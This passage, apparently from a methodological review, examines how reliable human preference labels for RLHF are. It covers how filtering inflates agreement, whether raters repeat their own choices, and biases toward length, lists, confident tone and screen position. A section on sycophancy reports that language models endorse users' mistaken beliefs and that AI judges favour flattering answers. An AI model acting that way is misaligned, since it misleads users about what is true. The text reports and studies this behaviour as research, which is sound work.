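A published agreement coefficient can depend heavily on how researchers handle the labels. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 raters score individual answers on a five-point scale. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest of up to five scores per answer, and had the vendor remove raters whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped answers on which raters still differed by more than two points, by which stage they had discarded about half of the annotations.

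In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the HelpSteer2 scores without discarding any. They subtracted each rater's score for one answer from the same rater's score for the other, and treated the difference as a preference. Weighted kappa was 0.389. They also examined MultiPref, in which 189 crowd workers compared pairs of answers directly and could declare a tie. Four people labelled each pair, and weighted kappa was lower, at 0.268.

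NVIDIA also asked raters to compare the HelpSteer2 answers directly, without the option of a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the closest labels and dropped pairs on which raters were widely split. They later used the same filter for HelpSteer3. Removing pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised kappa further, to 0.878.

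Keeping only the closest labels guarantees some of that increase. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always pick the same answer, so a project that kept the three closest labels would report perfect agreement. With six grades of preference, the effect is weaker but still raises agreement. The 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 describes labels that had already been filtered this way, so it measures how close the remaining labels are, not how often two of the project's 6,400 raters would have agreed. For that question, the raw 0.489 from the earlier dataset is more informative.

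Some researchers report agreement both before and after filtering. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer-science students label 720 pairs from the helpful-and-harmless dataset, with two students per pair. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions. Weighted kappa was 0.43, and rose to 0.72 once they removed the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. They take the higher figure as evidence that the remaining data is of good quality, but removing disagreements raises measured agreement no matter what caused the disagreements.

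Their results also depend on how ties are counted. The students chose the same option, including "no preference", on 59% of pairs. If a "no preference" from either student counts as agreeing with any choice by the other, agreement rises to 81%.

### Agreement in newer datasets

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 give no clear sign that raters agree more than they used to. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to choose between long research reports. The experts agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, about as often as the summarisation raters in 2020. The researchers had discarded weak reports so that the experts compared only the two best for each question.

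*PrivacyAlign* selected pairs in the opposite way, keeping a pair for labelling only if at least two of three AI models favoured the same response. This would have removed many closely matched pairs and may partly explain the higher agreement of 78.1%. Raters could also revise their labels after seeing an AI-generated summary of how the two responses differed. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers images, video and audio as well as text, reports an alpha of 0.701 among a small group of PhD students who judged each pair by a written criterion. The project dropped 15% of its samples because the students could not reach consensus.

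| Source | Task | Raters | Answer scale | Treatment of close, tied or disputed pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Compare two summaries | At least 21 | Nine points, reduced to a choice | Left out indifferent answers when comparing raters with researchers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank 4–9 outputs | About 40 | Ranking | No removal reported with the figure | 72.6% |
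| Bai and colleagues | Compare two chat replies | About 20 supplied most of the data at one stage | Strength of preference, reduced to a choice | Left the weakest preferences out of the dataset | 63%, with researchers |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Compare two replies | 189, four per pair | Clear or slight preference, or a tie | Kept ties and disputed pairs | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
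| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Score two replies | About 1,000, three to five per pair | 1–5 for each reply | Kept ties and disputed pairs | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Compare two replies | Three to five per pair | −3 to +3, no tie | Dropped outlying labels, disputed pairs and near-ties | Weighted kappa 0.489 before, 0.878 after |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Compare two replies, including code and 13 languages | Over 6,400, three to five per pair | −3 to +3, no tie | Dropped outlying labels and disputed pairs | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
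| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Compare two replies | 33, two per pair | −2 to +2, with "no preference" | Dropped the most disputed pairs | Weighted kappa 0.43 before, 0.72 after |
| *Omni-Reward* | Compare two outputs by a written criterion | A small group of PhD students | Preferred output | Dropped 15% of samples for lack of consensus | Alpha 0.701 |
| Lv and colleagues | Compare two research reports | 16, at least three per pair | Choice of one report | Left out easy pairs | 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
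| Tamber and colleagues | Compare two agent actions | 599, at least two per pair | Preferred response | Kept pairs on which most AI judges agreed | 78.1%, kappa 0.606 |

Expertise and time do not remove the disagreement either. In *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

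Narrower questions have more effect on agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of overall preferences. Agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the two were judged separately. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters checked work only against specific factual, quantitative and structural criteria, and they agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. They had far less to weigh up than the raters in *GDPval*, and may have been no more careful.

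### Agreement between people and models

Developers increasingly use models as judges, and they often defend the practice by showing that a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The most detailed test of this claim uses political texts instead of preference labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no classification task, such as whether a text concerned taxes or used moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per study, using the same written instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

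Agreement among the three people varied widely, from an alpha of 0.869 for negative campaigning to −0.022 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. In the more reliable studies, they matched a person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed.

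Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who consistently agreed with the three researchers less than recent models did. They conclude that a disagreement between a model and a careful person should not automatically count as the model's error. The results support that conclusion, but they do not show that either the model's labels or the person's are correct.

Agreement rates alone do not show which rater is right. Suppose two people and a model label 100 texts, each text has a correct answer of yes or no, and any two of the three agree on 70 texts. The model may be right every time, if each person is wrong on 30 texts and they share 15 of those mistakes. But one of the people could equally be right every time, if the model and the other person are each wrong on 30 texts and share 15 of those mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the true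 labels, and offer their comparison only as indirect evidence of validity. A further complication is that GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions and was also one of the 13 models. The researchers checked its drafts against the original papers, and found similar results for three studies that had their own detailed instructions.

A model can also agree with a group better than the group's members do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated how well 900 responses supported the user's control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 model reached an alpha of 0.583 with the average human score, while individual workers averaged 0.320 with the average of the other workers' scores. In *SteuerLLM*, the three graders agreed poorly with one another, but an automated grader tracked their pooled scores closely. Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual raters, so a grader without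 strong quirks of its own will tend to score close to the average, even when the average reflects a mistake that most of the group makes.

Models do not always agree with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. For *MKA*, the figures were 96.2% and 99.8%. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement between models and people. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that pre-trained models agreed with each other more than their students did, and suggest that this may come from bias and a lack of diversity in the models.

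### Shared bias and common instructions

Real raters can agree because they share a bias, like the raters who always pick the longer answer. In the helpful-and-harmless project, Bai and colleagues noticed that raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Two raters who like an answer for its sources without checking them will agree. Clicking on the links would reveal the problem, but comparing the raters with a model trained on their labels would not.

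Instructions can also produce agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, alpha among the same three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, probably because they were now answering the same question. But alpha could have risen just as much if the new rules had defined the concept badly. The researchers point out that a rule to label every unclear text "no" may increase agreement while making the labels less valid.

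Preference labelling offers many such rules. Suppose raters are split over two correct answers, one short and one detailed, and the developers then add a rule that the shorter answer wins whenever both are correct. Agreement on such pairs could approach 100%. That helps if the developers want to measure compliance with their own standard, but not if they want to know which answer people find more helpful. For their Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues instead told 3,603 raters to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. Raters with such instructions will usually agree less, but when they do agree, the guidelines are less likely to be the reason.

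## Does the same rater give the same answer twice?

When two raters disagree, they may hold settled views, or they may be wavering between the two answers. In the earlier example, 73% of raters chose answer A. This could be because each rater picks A 73% of the time, or because 73% of raters always pick it. In both cases, two raters drawn at random will match about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). To distinguish the two cases, the same raters must judge the same two answers again. Wavering raters will repeat their first choice about 61% of the time, while settled raters will repeat it every time.

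Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, argues that raters who are inconsistent with themselves also agree less with one another and are less accurate against a standard. Raters who all tend to prefer the same response but sometimes choose the other will disagree on some pairs even though they share the same preference.

### Seventy-five comparisons, repeated after three days

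*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. The five options ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer on 51 of the 75, or 68.0%.

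People repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

In some of the other 24 comparisons, the rater probably switched to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice, since participants in the wider study gave that answer in 148 of 821 judgements. Such a switch counted as a mismatch because everyone had picked a side on all 75 pairs the first time.

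If we ignore ties, we can use the 68% to estimate how strongly these people favoured one answer. Suppose a rater gives their usual answer with the same probability, a, on every pair. They give the usual answer twice with probability a², and the other answer twice with probability (1 − a)². Agreement is therefore a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.68 when a is 0.80 (0.64 + 0.04).

As with agreement between raters, a very different pattern could also produce the 68% figure. The raters might have a settled answer on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). In the first case every label contains some information about what the rater prefers, while in the second nearly two-thirds contain none. A third round of judgements would not distinguish the two cases, because in both, all three answers would match on 52% of pairs. A fourth round would separate them only slightly,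 with all four answers matching on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second.

The same arithmetic affects how developers should judge a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that a model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, and describes this as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. How much the model could still improve depends on how the raters' uncertainty was spread across pairs. A model that always predicted the rater's usual answer would match 73.9% of labels if the raters were settled on some pairs and guessing on the rest, but about 85% if they leaned equally firmly on every pair.

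These results come from only ten people. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is larger because each person supplied several of them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although the researchers used it to justify leaving slight preferences out of their model tests. Some people may have remembered their choices after three days, which would raise agreement. Some may also have cared less about their questions by then. One participant, for example, had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day.

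Raters can be more consistent when the categories are well defined. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled news articles by topic, then relabelled them later without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.80. By comparison, 68% agreement on a choice between two equally common options corresponds to about 0.36. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same test, so a model can be more repeatable than a person, whether or not its labels are more accurate.

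### Answers without opinions, and preferences built while answering

Survey researchers worried about unstable answers long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion for the question to measure, and researchers call their answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues explain in a review of this work that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option can dramatically change a survey's results. The NVIDIA scale described earlier had no zero, so its raters had to state a preference on every pair they considered valid.

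A second line of research concerns people who do have reasons for their answers, but assemble them on the spot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Typically they choose the gamble with the better chance of winning and put the higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Slovic argued in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, that people often build a preference while answering, from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. A rater might similarly prefer answer A in a direct comparison but give answer B the higher score. (Whether there was anything to measure before the question is partly a philosophical matter.)

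The two explanations call for different responses from developers. A non-attitude contains no information about the rater's values, so Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains some information, because it reflects things the rater cares about, but it may change if the question is worded differently. The researchers add two more categories: measurement artefacts, such as a misread answer, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

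### Searching for contradictions in existing data

To find out how common these problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, most of whom then talked with language models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as the example for 100.

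Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms had planned repeats, so Ghafouri's team searched for near-repeats. They used a model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted two prompts from the same rater as a match if their similarity was above 0.9 in PRISM or above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

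These percentages overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71 pairs, the rater may have liked one answer more. The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other. A rater who scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher did the task well but still counts as inconsistent.

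In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, the rate for PRISM is much higher, about 55%, and barely changes with the similarity threshold. But at the same threshold of 0.9, this check covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683. PRISM contains 42,306 pairs of rival answers to the same opening prompt, and these probably make up most of the larger pool. If so, the 55% mainly reflects raters giving different scores to different answers, as they were supposed to.

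### The 44 identical items

The strongest evidence from PRISM comes from 44 cases in which the same rater gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues coded each case for content type, answer quality, score pattern, whether criteria might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They then assigned each case to one of their four categories.

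| Category | Cases | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
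| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection is not good | 63, 85 | Use for training |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They acknowledge that the sample can't show how common each category is among labels in general, so the share of non-attitudes in it (25 of 44, or 57%) can't be applied to all preference labels.

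Kirk and colleagues had already checked a different set of 44 items, not selected by score, in which one rater had scored identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two versions of a model had given the same reply. The two scores differed by a median of one point and a mean of 5.8, and three-quarters of the differences were no larger than 6.25. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. The check suggests that gaps of 15 points or more are exceptions when one person scores the same answer twice. But most of these duplicates appeared together, so it shows how steadily people use a slider, not whether their views last for days.

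Some of the inconsistent cases may not be ratings made at different times either. In each turn after the first of a PRISM conversation, the rater scored two answers from the same model. Some of the paper's example prompts, such as one thanking the model for its advice, clearly come from these later turns. Raters probably saw some of the identical answers together, although the greeting with three scores must span more than one turn. A 50-point gap between two copies on one screen is more likely to come from inattention, or from a belief that one answer had to score higher, than from a change of mind.

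The four categories depend heavily on the researchers' interpretation. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that their categories capture real distinctions. But they had classified cases as non-attitudes largely because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, so the pattern was almost guaranteed. They concede that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

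Even as the researchers interpret them, the results give limited support to their claim that these failures are common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and none of those was a non-attitude. All 25 non-attitudes concerned generic exchanges or factual questions, such as whether it is acceptable to bury a geocache. The very limited evidence on contested topics is of preferences that shift.

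### Does wording change the score?

Of the seven matched pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues judged three to be the same request in different words. In one pair, both prompts were requests for a way to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels by manipulating its boron controls and overriding its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to the first version and 0 to the second. Across the three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

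The three pairs behaved differently:

| Topic of the pair | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear change in the average score. Random variation should mostly cancel out across 91 raters, so the 15-point drop suggests that something about the second version made it seem less dangerous. About as many raters changed their scores by a large amount on the software pair, but some raised them and others lowered them. These raters may have reacted differently to the wording, or their scores might have varied just as much if they had rated the same prompt twice. The data can't show which, because nobody rated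 an identical prompt again.

The Goldman Sachs prompts also differ. One is about which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. Raters agreed that both were harmless, and their scores were so close to zero that they had little room to differ.

For the other four pairs, a single researcher decided in advance which prompt was worse. In 31 of 392 observations (7.9%), the rater scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. The researchers think such reversals are probably non-attitudes, but say that unusual values could also explain them.

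They also ran their own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. Scores shifted by 17.7 points on average, and the shift was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. About 13% of participants, which would be two people, gave scores at least 15 points apart. Such a large average is hard to explain if so few people's scores differed by that much.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

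Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Here, "inconsistent" describes raters whose scores vary a lot among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance (spread) of the rater's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as scores picked at random. The average rater's ratio was below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict who had a high ratio.

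Raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than raters with high ratios. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and is not just random noise around a shared value.

But a rater can have a high ratio without being inconsistent. Suppose five self-harm prompts range from fairly mild to severe. A strict rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, which gives a variance of 16. A more lenient rater scores them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, which gives a variance of 450. If random selections of either rater's scores have a variance of 900, the ratios are about 0.02 and 0.5. The lenient rater looks far less consistent, although each rater might repeat their own scores exactly next week. The ratios differ because the strict rater's scores are bunched at the top of the scale, while the lenient rater's scores distinguish between the prompts. Dividing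 by each rater's own baseline corrects for people who use a narrow range throughout, but not for those who reach the top of the scale only in certain themes. At least part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore be an artefact of the ratio.

The published 18.6% figure seems to count labels reversed by removing the consistent raters as well as those reversed by removing the inconsistent ones. To calculate majority labels, the researchers split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew groups of five, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with groups drawn from all raters, groups drawn only from the consistent half reversed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so removing the inconsistent half changed 11.3% of labels. Groups drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed the label on 11 prompts. Adding the two counts gives 28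 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure.

Removing half of any group will change some close votes, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 reversals are due to inconsistency. Close votes are also unusually common in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A typical safety dataset, with more obvious cases, would probably have fewer reversals.

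### Inattention, noise and the value of filtering

A simpler explanation for unstable scores is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency varies with wording and content. A few careless raters are therefore unlikely to have caused the whole problem, but brief lapses remain possible, since someone can pass every attention check and still misplace a slider. The link with content is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on the researchers' own classification.

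Another objection is that developers could keep all the labels and model the noise better, for example by adding terms for individual raters and items to the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers accept that such models exist, but reply that a label with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single noise term would not separate the two. They also argue that standard noise models handle a bias towards leniency poorly. The first reply is stronger, because with one judgement per item, even an elaborate model may not separate raters with no opinion from those with an unusual one. Leniency is less of an obstacle, since a model can include a term for how strictly each rater scores.

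The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency leads to better reward models. The summarisation project discussed earlier gained nothing from excluding raters who often disagreed with others, though that is different from excluding raters who disagree with themselves. Excluding unstable labels could do harm if it removes the close cases on which people have weak but real preferences.

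Planned repeats would answer many of these questions fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, either in another session or after at least 20 other items. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, and 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If raters gave the same answer on about 68% of repeats, 500 repeats would estimate the rate for the whole dataset to within about four percentage points, and each rater's 100 repeats would estimate that person's rate to within about nine. The researchers' recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater would leave a margin of 20 to 24 points, too wide to rank anyone except the most erratic raters.

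Amidei proposes having raters compare three answers in pairs, then checking whether their choices fit a single ranking. This needs no second session, which saves money and avoids the fatigue that repeats can cause. A rater who answers at random will pass 13 times in 27 (48%) if ties are allowed, but 75% of the time if they are not, so Amidei considers the check unsuitable for forced choices. It also works poorly for broad criteria such as overall quality. The rater described earlier, who always picks the answer that is better on two of accuracy, clarity and brevity, would fail the check despite giving the same three labels every time.

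## What besides quality sways raters, and what reaches the trained model?

Even a perfectly repeatable label may reflect something other than the quality it is meant to measure. An answer's length, layout, tone and position on the screen can all affect the label. The damage depends partly on whether the resulting errors are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a careful rater would pick answer A over answer B with probability p, and slips of attention then flip every label with probability e. A recorded label favours A if the rater chose A and no flip occurred, or if the rater chose B and a flip did occur:

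observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Let p be 0.80, the rate that would produce the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and let e be 0.10. The observed rate is then 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), so replacing p with the observed rate shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 1.05. With enough labels, answer A will still score higher as long as e is below 0.5. At an e of 0.10, however, developers need nearly twice as many labels to identify the preferred answer with the same confidence.

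Large gaps shrink the most. If careful raters would pick A 95% of the time, the same flips cut the gap from 2.94 to 1.82. No gap can exceed 2.20, because at most 90% of the labels can favour one answer. A reward model trained on such labels will understate how bad the worst answers are.

Now suppose raters make no slips, but on 20% of pairs ignore the content and pick the longer answer. If two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.41 in its favour. Collecting more labels only makes that wrong estimate more precise. The bias can also reverse the order of two answers, since a shorter answer that careful raters would prefer 55% of the time now wins only 44% (0.8 × 0.55).

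Developers can sometimes turn a systematic error into a random one. If the software places the answers at random, a rater who picks the left-hand answer on 20% of pairs, whatever it is, has the same effect as a 10% flip rate. Random placement doesn't do this for biases toward length or tone, because those are properties of the answer itself, whichever side it appears on.

### Length and formatting

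*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of what overall scores capture. Crowd workers scored 900 texts, mostly written by models, on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive. But longer answers often contain more useful material, so this pattern doesn't show whether raters preferred the length itself or the added content.

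In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. In 1,530 comparisons, they chose the work of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That work was also usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality documents to reverse the difference in length, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimated that length is associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance. Applied to the whole dataset, that would be about 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%.

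The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues also warn that the estimate may not measure a bias, since good legal work often covers edge cases and details that add length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) got a different result after having a model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon. For each of five features, the study took the majority of three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. On average, people's choices had a weak negative correlation (−0.12) with the exaggerated feature.

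The two results are compatible. The second study's rewrites padded answers with redundant phrases, while the longer legal documents may have contained more analysis. People might also reject obvious padding in a short answer but rely on length to judge a document that is hard to check. The median time per comparison was 1.92 minutes, and Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as favouring length may partly explain the lawyers' speed.

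Raters seem to like lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, though these were ordinary answers that may have differed in other ways too. In the rewritten pairs, models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so most people must have preferred it as well. That preference is an error if raters are meant to judge accuracy, but perhaps not if they are meant to judge usefulness, because a list can be easier to follow.

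### Confident tone and factual errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language, or gave them no instruction about style. Crowd workers then marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. Their guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 outputs themselves as an estimate of the true error rate. Leaving out refusals, the shares of outputs with factual errors were as follows:

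| Tone | Found by crowd workers | Found by researchers | Shortfall in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers reported fewer. The researchers' figures are less reliable. They come from 300 outputs across five conditions, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is about 14 outputs and 12.5% is perhaps six. The crowd workers' figures come from several times as many outputs. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

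A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect a specific judgement about it. In the first experiment, some answers were paired with the wrong prompt. This made them irrelevant but no less factual, and the guidelines asked raters to mark factual errors regardless of the request. Crowd workers still marked more factual errors in these answers. So even when raters are asked only about accuracy, other qualities can influence the label.

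Later results show a weaker effect for jargon, another way of sounding expert. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the answer with jargon was labelled as preferred only 54.4% of the time, and on the rewritten pairs people favoured jargon much less than reward models did. These results don't overturn the finding on tone, because they measure which answer people prefer rather than whether people notice mistakes.

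### Agreement with the user and with the rater

Language models often endorse a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy. Studies from 2022 onwards found that it tends to increase with model size and after preference training. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in existing preference labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma's team found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. But a statistical control can miss other differences between the answers.

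The controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues found less preference for sycophancy. On 100 opinionated questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", people chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so raters could still modestly prefer agreement. They were also reading flattery aimed at somebody else. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, so replacing the raters with models would have increased the bias toward sycophancy.

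Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with a false belief because they find the agreeable answer kinder to the user, or because they hold the same belief themselves. If shared belief is an important reason, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, as happened in the helpful-and-harmless project and in PRISM. The researchers offer this as a conjecture. Developers could test it by recording what prompt writers and other raters believe, then giving both groups the same pairs of answers to label.

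### Position on the screen and beliefs about the model

The best-known evidence on position comes from an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Survey researchers have also found that people favour the first or last option in a list. But Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) wrote in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that they knew of no study that had measured such biases in RLHF. The near-zero average in the NVIDIA dataset suggests that raters there had little shared preference for either side.

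Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal what swayed them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page that asked for the justification showed the rejected answer as if it were the chosen one. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some participants noticed more than they reported, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The swaps came after the choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. But it does make the written justifications that projects such as NVIDIA's collect weaker evidence of why a rater preferred an answer.

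Raters' beliefs about a model matter because the best behaviour can depend on the model's ability. A tight overtaking manoeuvre may be sensible for a skilled driver and reckless for a poor one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these beliefs with videos of a simulated self-driving car. They recruited 259 people, primed some to think the car was safe and others to think it was unsafe, and had each person compare 15 pairs of videos. After exclusions, they analysed 46 people per group.

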